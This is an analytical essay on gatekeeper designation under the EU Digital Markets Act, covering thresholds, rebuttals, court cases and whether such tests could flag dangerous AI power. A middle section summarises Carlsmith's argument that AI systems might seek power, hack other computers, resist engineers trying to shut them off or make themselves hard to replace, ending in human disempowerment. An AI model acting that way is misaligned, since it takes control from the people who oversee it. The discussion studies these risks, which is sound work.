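# Gatekeeper designation under the EU Digital Markets Act as a test for entrenched AI power

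## Gatekeepers, abuse of dominance and dangerous AI power

The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) of the European Parliament and Council is a European Union regulation for very large digital platforms. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, designate a company as a gatekeeper for one or more of its services. A gatekeeper has to follow certain duties, for instance on how it combines personal data and how it treats the businesses that sell through it. The Commission bases the designation on the company's size, its users and how durable its hold on them is, without first having to show that the company did anything wrong.

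The Commission's list of gatekeepers includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which also build large AI systems or rent out the computers that run them. Researchers who study severe risks from AI worry about a different kind of power, in which an AI system, or the people who control one, might do damage that nobody else could stop. The DMA is a working example of a structural threshold, which tests what position someone holds, regardless of what they have done with it. The Parliament and Council wrote it to keep digital markets fair and open to rivals, not to make AI safe, so it is an open question whether a test of the same type could identify dangerous AI power.

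### Competition law before the DMA

Even before the Digital Markets Act, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibited companies from abusing a dominant position. The Commission has to establish several things before it can apply this rule.

In an abuse of dominance case, the Commission first defines the market by identifying which products customers treat as interchangeable and the area in which sellers compete under similar conditions. One common test is whether enough customers would switch to something else if a monopolist raised the price by a small but significant amount. If they would, the market includes more than that product. The Commission then has to show that the company is dominant in that market, meaning that it can act to some extent independently of its competitors. A high market share is the usual starting point, but the Commission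 also considers how easily rivals could enter or expand and whether customers are strong enough to bargain. Finally, the Commission has to show abuse, which is conduct that shuts out competitors or imposes unfair terms on trading partners. The company may respond that its conduct was objectively justified.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), restated that EU law penalises only the abusive exploitation of a dominant position, not dominance itself. This is an ex post rule, which applies after a breach is proven, whereas an ex ante rule binds before anyone has shown wrongdoing.

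The judgment ended the Google Shopping case, which shows how long the ex post route can take. On 27 June 2017 the Commission found that Google had favoured its own price-comparison service in 13 European countries. Google put its own comparison results in the primary position on its general search pages, in boxes with pictures and text. Competing services appeared as plain blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms were prone to push down the page. The Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000. Google and its parent company Alphabet challenged the decision before the General Court, the EU's lower court. On 10 November 2021 that court upheld the fine but annulled one part of the decision, because it found that even potential anticompetitive effects on the market for general search had not been proven. The Court of Justice dismissed the final appeal on 10 September 2024.

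Google's infringement ran from 2008 to 2017, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *EU court upholds €2.4 billion fine against Google*. The decision against Google came some nine years after the conduct began, and the courts took another seven years to finish. The law firm Hammarskiöld called the affair a 15-year saga. The first nine years probably mattered more to Google's rivals, since an appeal does not in principle suspend the decision under challenge. The outcome also did not settle the next case, because the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a dominant company does not break the law every time it treats its own products better than a competitor's. Google broke the law in the specific circumstances of its market, and the Commission would have to prove the circumstances afresh for another company.

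The European Parliament and Council gave slow enforcement under the existing rules as one reason for the DMA. In the recitals, the explanatory clauses that open an EU law, they wrote that this enforcement takes place after the conduct has occurred and requires "an extensive investigation of often very complex facts". They also objected that Article 102 does not cover companies that can harm digital markets without being dominant in the competition-law sense. The DMA applies alongside Article 102.

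Friso Bostoen's *Understanding the Digital Markets Act* treats the supposed failure of Article 102 as an assumption that still needs testing against the record of competition law. The long and hard-fought Google Shopping case can illustrate that assumption, but one case is not enough to establish it.

### What makes a company a gatekeeper

The DMA has two stated aims, fairness and contestability. Contestability is how easily rivals can enter a market and challenge the firms already there. Bostoen describes fairness as protecting competition among the businesses on a platform, and contestability as promoting competition between platforms.

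A company can become a gatekeeper only through a core platform service, and Article 2(2) lists ten kinds:

- online intermediation services, such as app stores and marketplaces
- search engines
- social networks
- video-sharing platforms
- messaging services that do not rely on telephone numbers
- operating systems
- web browsers
- virtual assistants
- cloud computing
- online advertising

Under Article 3(1), a company that runs such a service is designated a gatekeeper only if it meets three conditions. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. Its service must be an important gateway for business users to reach end users. And it must have an entrenched and durable position, or be likely to have one in the near future. A business user is a person or company that reaches customers through the service, and an end user is any other person or company that uses it.

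The European Parliament and Council justified the gateway requirement by reasoning that when very many businesses depend on one service to reach very many people, its provider can influence how those businesses operate, to its own advantage. In their account, providers become entrenched because serving one more user costs almost nothing, the service gains value as more people join it, switching is troublesome, and the provider accumulates data that newcomers lack. They described some of these companies as extremely difficult to challenge, however innovative the challenger. Article 3 sets numerical thresholds for presuming that a company meets the three requirements. A company can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also use its judgement to designate a company that falls short of the thresholds.

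The DMA entered into force on 1 November 2022 and took effect on 2 May 2023 (Wright, Argo and Machin, *The EU's Digital Markets Act explained*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal*, the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft on 6 September 2023, added Apple's tablet operating system on 29 April 2024 and the travel company Booking on 13 May 2024, and removed Meta's Marketplace on 23 April 2025. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services at the end of 2025. The Commission added two cloud services on 8 December 2026, as announced in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

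| Gatekeeper | Designated services |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Search, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, YouTube, Android, Chrome, online advertising |
| Amazon | Marketplace, Amazon Advertising, Amazon Web Services (from December 2026) |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari |
| Booking | Booking.com |
| ByteDance | TikTok |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Meta Ads |
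| Microsoft | Windows, LinkedIn, Azure (from December 2026) |

The Commission designated Google Shopping in the first round, four months after the DMA took effect and a year before the Court of Justice closed the abuse case about the service. Once the Commission has listed a service, the company has six months to comply. The comparison with the abuse case makes the DMA look slightly better than it should, because a designation decides much less. It establishes no wrongdoing and carries no fine.

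### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Concern about dangerous AI starts from a different idea of power. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, laid out the concern as a chain of six premises. Each assumes that the earlier ones hold, and together they describe a catastrophe by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as hacking, scientific research, persuasion and strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
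2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
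6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the original figure subjective and highly unstable. The argument as used here does not depend on that figure.

He defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing resources, infrastructure and social influence. Misaligned power-seeking is an active effort by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid to show what the definition excludes. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply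 only one. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it would be seeking power only if it also did something like hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

Carlsmith argues that a flawed system might seek power because power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation will tend to have a reason to acquire it. He points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The agents learned to seize and lock movable blocks and ramps, although their rewards depended only on seeing or not being seen. He treats the tendency as an empirical claim that could be false, for example if training produces systems that never consider plans involving power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his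 premises so that misalignment and power-seeking are separate claims, which makes it easier to accept one and doubt the other.

Ordinary profit-seeking is a borderline case under this definition. Carlsmith lists selling products and services among the ways a misaligned system could get money, and he notes that its main route to power could be largely peaceful. But an AI system that makes sales because its designers built it to is doing what they intended, so it does not count as power-seeking in his sense, even if half a continent comes to depend on it. It may well count if it protects its sales by making itself hard to replace, which nobody asked it to do, though both versions look like a successful product from outside.

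The designers' intentions are not always a clear guide either. Carlsmith considers developers who think their system will probably seek power, do not want it to, and deploy it anyway. He counts the result as unintended but admits that this classification is not particularly principled. He classes corporations as human agents, adding that this need not make them harmless. His argument does not cover their pursuit of profit, however much power it brings them.

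### Who holds the power, and what a test can examine

A test for dangerous power must specify whether it applies to a company, a service or an AI system. A company has power through its money, contracts and assets. A service has power through the people and businesses that depend on it, and that power can stay with the service when the company is sold. An AI system would have power of its own if its actions controlled resources or decisions in a way its owner could not simply override. One company may run several AI models, and the same model may operate inside many companies' services. The DMA deals with this partly by designating a company as a gatekeeper for particular services. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows but not for its browser, Edge, an omission that the rival browser company Opera has challenged in court.

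Whoever designs the test must also choose whether it examines position, conduct or capability. Position covers the size, users and resources of a company or AI system, and how long it has had them. Conduct is what it has done, and a conduct finding is a ruling that it did a particular harmful or forbidden thing. Capability is what it could do if it tried. An Article 102 case requires proof of position and then of conduct, while a DMA designation rests on position. Carlsmith's first premise concerns the capability of AI systems, and his fourth concerns their conduct. Capability can exist without position, since an AI system still in the laboratory may be able to do great harm and have no users.

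Position may or may not be better evidence of danger than conduct, but it has some bearing on Carlsmith's worry. He writes that a system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows. He also expects how much money a misaligned system could gain to depend partly on its starting position. A structural threshold would try to measure that position.

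This reference uses the term *risk-relevant power* to compare companies, services and AI systems. It means control over resources, decisions or dependent users so great that misuse or misaligned action could do severe harm that others could not readily stop or reverse. This is the reference's own working definition, which has no standing in EU law and is not used by Carlsmith.

"Misuse" covers people who direct a company or a system towards harm, and "misaligned action" covers a system that causes harm through its own faulty objectives. Neither has to have happened yet. Whether a system has risk-relevant power depends largely on how readily people could stop and reverse the harm. If engineers can switch Carlsmith's grid system off and restore supply within the hour, it lacks such power, whatever its flaws. But if nobody can run the grid without it for months, it may have such power even if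 it never sought any. The words "severe" and "readily" are vague, so a regulator would have to replace them with measurable criteria.

Measurable stand-ins for power misclassify some cases. A false positive designates someone who lacks the power the test looks for, and a false negative misses someone who has it. Competition lawyers have long argued over which mistake does more harm. In *Information, Innovation, and Competition Policy for the Internet*, Howard Shelanski discusses the argument that courts and agencies should presume against intervening in digital markets because wrongly intervening does much more damage than wrongly holding back. He grants that such caution is often justified. A 2019 report for the Commission, *Competition Policy for the Digital Era*, leaned the other way for highly concentrated markets with strong network effects and high barriers to entry. In a passage that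 Informa Connect quotes, it suggested erring towards banning conduct that might harm competition and requiring the established firm to prove its conduct benign. The report did not, however, take up the call for a new general regulatory framework.

Severe risk changes this balance. If the Commission overlooks a monopolist, it can still bring an abuse case years later, as it did against Google. After a permanent loss of human control, the fifth step in Carlsmith's argument, no authority would be left to bring a case. This is a reason to tolerate more false positives, but only if the test has some connection to danger. If it has none, lowering the threshold burdens more harmless companies and may not catch any more dangerous ones.

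The purpose of the test also determines which results count as errors. Designating Booking.com can be correct under the DMA but a false positive for risk-relevant power, since a hotel-booking site has no obvious means of doing irreversible harm. The DMA would rightly exclude a small developer with few customers whose unreleased system could disable a country's hospitals, but excluding it from a test for severe risk would be a false negative.

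## The numerical thresholds and how a company can rebut them

Article 3(2) of the DMA sets numerical thresholds for each of the three requirements for a gatekeeper: significant impact, an important gateway, and an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meeting all the thresholds is a gatekeeper, but the company can rebut this presumption by showing that it is wrong in its case. The EU's AI Act has a similar presumption for the largest AI models.

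### The presumption as a formula

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for a service if this condition holds:

((T₁, T₂, T₃ ≥ €7.5 billion) OR (V₁ ≥ €75 billion)) AND (M ≥ 3) AND (E₁, E₂, E₃ ≥ 45 million) AND (B₁, B₂, B₃ ≥ 10,000)

The subscripts count back through the company's completed financial years, so 1 is the latest and 3 the earliest.

- T is the annual turnover of the whole corporate group in the EU.
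- V is the group's average market capitalisation over the year, or its fair market value if it has no listed shares.
- M is the number of EU member states in which it provides the same core platform service.
- E is the number of end users in the EU who are active in an average month.
- B is the number of business users established in the EU who are active during the year.

T, V and M are the evidence of significant impact. Meeting the user thresholds in the latest year is the evidence of an important gateway, and meeting them three years running is the evidence of an entrenched position. The formula merges these last two tests because a company that has met the user thresholds three years running has also met them in the latest year.

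A company needs either a high turnover or a high market value, but it must meet all the other thresholds. A company with enormous profits and 44 million end users is therefore not presumed to be a gatekeeper. The financial thresholds apply to the whole group, while the user thresholds apply to a single service. A service owned by a rich group therefore passes the financial test easily, while an independent company with the same users may fail it. A company that is already a gatekeeper for one service must notify the Commission of any other service that meets the user thresholds for three years.

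### What the figures stand for

All of these figures are indirect measures. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that high EU turnover and many EU users reflect a strong ability to earn money from those users, and that a high market value and as many users reflect the potential to do so in the near future. They took this earning power as a sign that the company is a gateway. They also thought turnover and market value show whether a group can pay to reinforce its position, for example by buying other companies.

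The legislators included market value partly to cover companies whose sales are still low but whose investors expect them to rise a lot. They wanted the threshold to reflect the average value of the largest listed companies in the EU. They also recognised that share prices can be misleading, so the Commission may need to look more closely at a company whose value was well below the threshold in earlier years and has swung out of proportion to the stock market. A value that stays above the threshold for three years strengthens the presumption.

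The legislators wanted the user thresholds to represent a substantial share of the EU's population and of all the businesses that use core platform services. The end-user threshold is about a tenth of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The three-year condition rests on the idea that a company is probably hard for rivals to challenge if it has served that many people and businesses, in at least three countries, for at least three years.

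The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies its first review of the DMA, traces the thresholds to these recitals and to the impact assessment for the original 2020 proposal. According to the document, the impact assessment identified risks of unfair practices, lasting gatekeeper power and market tipping, in which one company gets so far ahead that rivals can no longer catch up. It concluded that ex post enforcement alone could not sufficiently reduce these risks. That conclusion supports having thresholds of some kind, but it does not explain why the user threshold should be 45 million rather than 30 million.

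The thresholds are also imperfect proxies. A group's turnover may come from a business unrelated to the service. User numbers measure reach better than dependence, since a person who opens a service once a month counts the same as one who could not work without it. Three years of high figures show that a position has lasted, which is some evidence, but not proof, that it is hard to dislodge. The Commission can update the method for counting users, but the recitals bar it from changing the thresholds, which would take a new law.

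### How companies count their users

The company counts its own users, following a method set out in an annex to the DMA. It has to explain how it applied the method and what it did to avoid counting people twice or missing them. If the Commission doubts the result, the company has to supply a different measure. The count must be precise or the best available approximation, but the annex gives companies no legal basis for tracking people in order to count them.

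Each person counts once a month as an end user, and each business counts once a year, however often they use the service. Companies with logged-in accounts start from those, so that someone who uses both a phone and a laptop is counted only once. If people can also use the service without logging in, the company must add a measure that includes them, such as one based on internet addresses or cookies. The monthly figure is an average over most of the financial year. The company may leave out an unusual month, but it must keep peaks that return every year, such as those from annual sales promotions.

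What makes someone an active user depends on the service:

| Service | Active end user (monthly) | Active business user (yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Anyone who used it, for example by making a query | A business with a website in the index |
| Social network | Anyone who used it, for example by logging in, scrolling or posting | A business with an account or listing that used the network in any way |
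| Messaging service | Anyone who took part in a communication | A business that communicated directly with an end user |
| Operating system | Anyone who used a device running it | A developer that offered software for it |
| Virtual assistant | Anyone who used it, for example by asking a question | A developer that offered an app for it, or made an existing app accessible through it |
| Cloud computing | Anyone who used the provider's cloud services for any kind of payment | A business that provided cloud services hosted on the provider's infrastructure |

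These definitions are broad in some places and narrow in others. A business only needs a website that a search engine has indexed to count as an active user of that search engine. For virtual assistants, only developers count as business users, so a shop that uses an assistant to write its product descriptions does not count.

A company can also change its user numbers by defining a service differently. Apple argued that the versions of its App Store for different devices were separate services, each of which would have needed enough users of its own. The General Court disagreed on 8 July 2026, treating them as one service because they all connect app developers with end users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

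Meta argued for a larger unit, telling the Commission that Messenger was only the chat function of Facebook and should not be listed separately. Under the annex, however, services in different legal categories are distinct even if a company offers them together, and the Commission noted that Messenger had its own apps. Meta then argued that the Commission should count only people who used Messenger separately from Facebook. The General Court of the European Union explained in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) that anyone who takes part in a Messenger conversation once in a month is an active end user of Messenger, whatever else they use, so the same person can count for several services.

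The evidence on Messenger's business users was surprisingly limited. Meta had data from a single week in September 2020, which it extrapolated to 2020, 2021 and 2022 at the Commission's request. The court accepted the result as the best available estimate because Meta had not offered a better one. The limited data matters little for a service like Messenger, which exceeded the threshold by a very large margin, but one week's data would be a poor basis for a finding about three years if a service had 11,000 business users.

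### Deadlines, and an invented service over five years

Under Article 3(3), a company has two months after meeting all the thresholds to notify the Commission. Under Article 3(4), the Commission then has 45 working days after receiving complete information to designate the company. If a company does not notify the Commission and then fails to answer a request for information, the Commission can designate it using the information it has.

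The Commission kept to this schedule in the first round. Meta notified its services on 3 July 2023, received the Commission's preliminary view on 26 July, replied in August and became a gatekeeper on 5 September. But a good deal of preparation came before the notification. Meta and the Commission had met at least six times since October 2022, and the Commission had sent at least seven requests for information.

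As an example, suppose that an independent company runs a video-sharing platform in ten member states, and its financial year is the calendar year.

| Year | Monthly end users | Business users | Group's EU turnover | Group's market value | User figures met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 6,000 | €0.4 billion | €20 billion | No |
| 2 | 48 million | 9,000 | €1.1 billion | €45 billion | No |
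| 3 | 60 million | 14,000 | €2.0 billion | €70 billion | Yes |
| 4 | 75 million | 25,000 | €3.2 billion | €90 billion | Yes |
| 5 | 90 million | 40,000 | €4.5 billion | €110 billion | Yes |

The platform has enough end users in Year 2 but is 1,000 business users short, so that year does not count. At the end of Year 4, the company's market value is high enough, but it has met the user figures for only two years. The presumption first applies on 1 January of Year 6, once Year 5 is complete. The company's EU turnover always stays well below €7.5 billion, but its market value is sufficient.

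The company then has until 1 March to notify the Commission. If the information is complete, the Commission has to decide by about mid-May, and the six months for compliance run until about mid-November. By then the platform has had more than 45 million end users for almost five years.

Suppose investors lose confidence and the company's average value in Year 5 is only €70 billion. The presumption does not apply, although the platform has the same users and businesses depend on it just as much. If a group with an annual EU turnover of €20 billion then buys the platform, the presumption applies because the buyer's turnover counts. Changes in a company's finances can decide whether the presumption applies even when the service stays the same.

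### Rebutting the presumption

Article 3(5) lets a company argue that it is not a gatekeeper even though it meets every threshold. It has to show that, "exceptionally", it does not satisfy the underlying requirements because of the circumstances in which the service operates. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them within the 45 working days. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

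The recitals list the kinds of evidence a company can use, including its absolute size, the number of member states in which it operates, and how far and for how many years its user numbers have exceeded the thresholds. The list also includes the importance of the company's service relative to the overall scale of services of that type. Other evidence is allowed, but the General Court of the European Union requires the company to challenge one of the three presumptions concretely and specifically with each argument.

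The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to discard two kinds of economic argument. A company may not dispute the market definition, for instance by arguing that a social network competes with television for people's attention, and it may not argue that its conduct makes products better or cheaper. Both would be important in an abuse of dominance case, but the legislators considered them irrelevant to designation. Allowing these arguments would also bring back much of the delay that the DMA was meant to avoid.

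Comparing a service with others of its type is much like calculating a market share, except that the comparison uses the DMA's legal categories and does not depend on which products customers would switch between. This similarity caused difficulty for Meta when it argued that Messenger carried very little of the communication between businesses and consumers. Meta cited figures for 2020 of 67 million such conversations a day by email and at most 5 million on Messenger. The court did not rule out this sort of evidence in principle, but it agreed with the Commission that Meta had taken a method of calculation from competition law without explaining why it was relevant here.

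The court was similarly strict about Meta's other evidence. Meta said that 73 per cent of end users had more than one online messaging service, which might suggest that businesses could reach them elsewhere. But the figure covered only Germany in 2021 and did not show how much time people spent on each service. Meta also said that only end users could start a conversation with a business on Messenger. It supplied evidence for this too late, for the first time in court, and the court added that a service can be a gateway even if businesses cannot start conversations on it. When Meta warned that the Commission's approach would discourage companies from developing separate features, the court replied that innovation is not among the criteria for designation.

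### TikTok's case

The standard the court applied to Meta comes from the General Court of the European Union's earlier judgment in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had challenged its designation and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. The court refused the suspension in February 2024 and dismissed the whole action on 17 July.

ByteDance's most interesting argument was that TikTok was a challenger that had won users from the established companies, Meta and Alphabet. The DMA is supposed to make this possible, so ByteDance argued that the Commission was penalising TikTok for competing successfully. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it "had rapidly consolidated its position" and had soon reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram (quoted in Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper'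 under the Digital Markets Act*).

This answer follows from the thresholds, which measure how large a service is and how long it has been that large, regardless of which competitors it had to beat. It is less convincing as an account of entrenchment. TikTok's rise is evidence that a newcomer could overcome the barriers around social networks at least once, and another newcomer might displace TikTok in the same way. The court could reasonably reply that a company can be hard to dislodge even if it arrived recently. Still, a platform might keep high user numbers for three years only because nobody has challenged it yet, so those numbers do not establish that it is entrenched.

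ByteDance also argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China and so was poor evidence of its impact on the EU. The court held that the group's high value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users. The court found some errors in the Commission's assessment of ByteDance's arguments but, according to Lawyers Week, decided that they did not affect whether the designation was lawful.

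The court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. ByteDance had wanted a lower standard of proof, under which reasonable doubts would be enough to force an investigation.

ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024. It challenged the standard of proof and argued that the General Court had distorted the evidence and applied the wrong test to people who use several platforms, according to MLex's *ByteDance's appeal over TikTok’s gatekeeper status published by top EU court* (2024). The Grand Chamber, a large panel of Court of Justice judges for important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes it as the first gatekeeper challenge under the DMA to reach that court.

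On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss ByteDance's appeal. An advocate general's opinion is independent and does not bind the judges, and this one covered only part of the case. The Court has not yet ruled.

*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, by the competition-law scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), explains what the opinion would change. Biondi kept the high standard, under which a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But he also concluded that if a company meets this standard, the Commission cannot reject its arguments without an investigation, even though Article 3(5) says only that it "may" open one. Four months earlier, in the Meta case, the General Court had read "may" as giving the Commission discretion. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, companies will gain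 this protection even though ByteDance loses.

Schrepel criticizes the standard itself. He searched 1,061 court judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment. In an Article 102 case, the authority carries the burden of proof and a company can offer the General Court new evidence, whereas in a designation the company carries the burden and has to submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel says this reversal is the design of the DMA and not a mistake in the opinion, which seems right. Whether it is unfair depends partly on how often companies with a good case fail to meet the standard.

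### Which services escaped designation

By April 2026, the European Commission had received 15 requests to rebut the presumption, and companies avoided designation in 12 of those cases. The Commission accepted seven requests outright and rejected three, for TikTok, Messenger and Facebook Marketplace. It opened market investigations into the other five, which covered Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and the social network X. None of the investigations led to a designation.

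The Commission accepted Alphabet's and Microsoft's arguments for Gmail and Outlook because the services use open standards and, as they currently work, are not an important gateway for businesses. Meta complained that this was inconsistent, since both services had several million business and end users. But the decision depended on how businesses can reach users rather than on the number of users. A shop can email a Gmail user from any provider, without a Google account, whereas it has to use Messenger to reach someone there.

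Apple's arguments about iMessage were strong enough for the Commission to open an investigation, and in February 2024 it decided not to designate the service. Businesses made little use of iMessage to reach customers in the EU, so it was not a gateway despite its many private users. Apple still challenged the Commission's decisions about iMessage in court, but the General Court ruled those actions inadmissible in July 2026.

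In February 2024 the Commission also cleared Bing, along with Edge and Microsoft Advertising. Bing has far more than 45 million users in the EU, but it is small next to Google Search, and businesses that want to be found through search depend mostly on Google.

In October 2024, after investigating for about five months, the Commission concluded that X was not an important gateway for business users to reach end users. X is influential in politics and journalism, but the DMA does not test for that kind of influence.

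Apple notified the Commission of Apple Ads and Apple Maps in November 2025, and early in 2026 the Commission decided not to designate either. Apple Maps had few users in the EU compared with similar services, and Apple Ads was a very small part of online advertising.

In almost all these cases the company met the numerical thresholds, but businesses either had other ways to reach the same people or were not using the service to reach them. The Commission had to look at how the service worked and what the alternatives were, because it could not have distinguished Gmail from Messenger by user counts alone.

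By the end of 2025, the presumption had applied to 35 services. The Commission had designated 23 of them because they met the thresholds, and the other 12 had escaped designation. (The Commission's list also had 23 services at the time, but it included Apple's tablet operating system, which the Commission had designated by judgement, and no longer included Marketplace, which it had removed.) By the Commission's own judgement, then, about a third of the 35 were false positives. The true share may be higher, because some companies may have accepted a designation that they could have rebutted.

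This rate also qualifies Schrepel's criticism. Most companies that attempted a rebuttal met the standard of proof or at least obtained an investigation, even though the standard looks severe on paper. They probably contested the services for which they had the best arguments, so the record does not show that the standard would be lenient for everyone.

### How Facebook Marketplace left the list

Marketplace is the only service that the Commission designated and later removed. Meta had described it as a place where private individuals sell things to each other, but businesses could also sell there through ordinary personal profiles, and the Commission needed a way to identify them. It used Meta's internal definition of a "power seller", a user who created at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80 per cent of them in the same category of goods. By that measure, Marketplace had more than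 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022.

On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited each user to 20 listings per category per month, and to five for vehicles, car parts and property. A user needed at least 23 listings in one category (80 per cent of 28, rounded up) to count as a power seller. Nobody could reach that number under the new limits, so Marketplace had no business users left by the Commission's measure. The Commission still designated it, based on figures from the previous three years.

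Meta took further measures in December 2023 and January 2024. The Commission then found that Marketplace had fallen below 10,000 business users and removed it from the list in April 2025. But by then the DMA's obligations had applied to Marketplace for more than a year, so Meta continued its court case against the original designation.

In June 2026 the General Court of the European Union annulled that designation. It held that the Commission had confused two tests. The Commission must look at the last three financial years to decide whether a service has had enough users for long enough, but it must use the facts on the day of its decision to determine whether the service is one of the ten kinds of core platform service. Marketplace therefore counted as an online intermediation service only if businesses could still sell there on that day. The court also found the Commission's reasoning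 vague and hypothetical. The Commission had written that people with 20 furniture listings a month "could still be considered business users", without explaining when they would be.

Meta got Marketplace off the list without having to lose any end users. That is a reasonable result for the DMA, because a service that few businesses use to reach customers is not much of a gateway. A test for risk-relevant power would need more carefully chosen measures. If a company could get below the threshold by changing a setting while keeping its control over resources or dependent users, it could cause a false negative whenever it had a reason to.

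### Are the thresholds arbitrary or too slow?

During the consultation for the 2026 review, some respondents praised the thresholds as well calibrated. Several gatekeepers and affiliated trade associations said the thresholds might be arbitrary, and suggested that legislators may have designed them to target companies from certain parts of the world. Other respondents said the thresholds overlook companies that control a region or a niche without reaching the EU-wide figures, and that a three-year look-back is too slow for rapidly changing services such as AI platforms.

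The European Commission replied that the thresholds are correct and that it saw no compelling reason to change the procedure. It argued that companies can correct false positives through rebuttal, and that the Commission can correct false negatives by designating a company on its own judgement. The Commission is assessing its own work, so its view deserves some caution.

Any numerical limit is partly arbitrary, since nothing important happens to a platform when it grows from 44.9 to 45.1 million users. This would be a serious problem if many services were close to the line, but most of the disputed ones were far from it. Marketplace had over ten times the required number of business users before Meta changed the rules. Six of the seven gatekeepers belong to American groups and the seventh is Chinese. This fits the suspicion about geography, but neutral thresholds would produce the same result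 if the largest platforms are American and Chinese.

The rebuttal record is better evidence of how well the thresholds are calibrated. If a third of the services that meet them are not gateways, the thresholds are a crude test, though useful for deciding which services to examine. Most errors have placed little burden on companies, because a company can usually show that its service is not a gateway before any duties apply. Marketplace was the exception, since duties applied to it before it was cleared.

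The complaint about speed is harder to answer. In the invented example above, almost five years pass between the service first reaching 45 million users and the company's first duties. The look-back is meant to separate a lasting position from a brief fashion, and a shorter period would catch more services that soon fade. The Commission's main answer to the complaint is its power to act sooner, and impose a limited set of duties, if it expects a company to become entrenched. By April 2026 it had never used this power.

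A wait this long could do much more harm in a test for severe risk. Businesses and governments might come to depend on an AI system within eighteen months, and a three-year test would not cover it when that dependence was easiest to reduce.

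## Designation by judgement when the numbers are not met

A company that misses one of the numerical thresholds can still become a gatekeeper. Article 3(8) of the DMA, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires the Commission to designate such a company if it provides a core platform service and meets the three underlying requirements. Lawyers call this qualitative designation. By December 2026 the Commission had used it for Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, and for two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure.

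The Commission must designate a company if it concludes that the company meets all three requirements. But Article 17 allows the Commission to open the market investigation that leads to such a conclusion and does not require it to, so in practice the Commission chooses which companies to investigate.

### The seven elements and the investigation

The Commission has to consider some or all of seven elements, depending on which are relevant to the company:

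- its size, including turnover and market value, and its operations and position
- the number of business users and end users
- network effects and advantages from data, such as access to personal data or better tools for analysing it
- effects of scale and scope, including those from its activities outside the EU
- lock-in, which covers both the cost of switching and the habits that stop people from switching or using several services side by side
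- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, which may let the company subsidise one business from another, combine data from several sources or extend its power into new areas
- other structural features of the company or the service

The list has no weights or minimum scores. The elements are only evidence for the three requirements, so a company whose customers cannot leave does not qualify if it has little impact on the EU's internal market. The last element is open-ended, but it too has to bear on one of the requirements, so the Commission could not use it to designate a company simply because its product was dangerous.

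The Commission must also take foreseeable developments into account, including planned mergers with other digital companies. It gets some advance notice of these because gatekeepers must report their intended acquisitions in the digital sector, even those too small for an EU merger review. By the end of 2025 the Commission had received 55 such reports, and most of the acquisitions in 2025 concerned AI. Only existing gatekeepers have to report, so the reports are least useful for identifying new ones.

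The Commission aims to send the company its preliminary findings within six months of opening an investigation and to decide within twelve, but neither deadline is binding. The Commission can demand data, ask for explanations of algorithms and inspect premises. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. A committee of member states gives an advisory opinion before the final decision. If the company seriously and persistently obstructs the investigation, the Commission may designate it as a gatekeeper based on the facts available.

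The burden of persuasion also changes sides, since the Commission has to show that a company below the thresholds is a gatekeeper.

### iPadOS, a narrow miss

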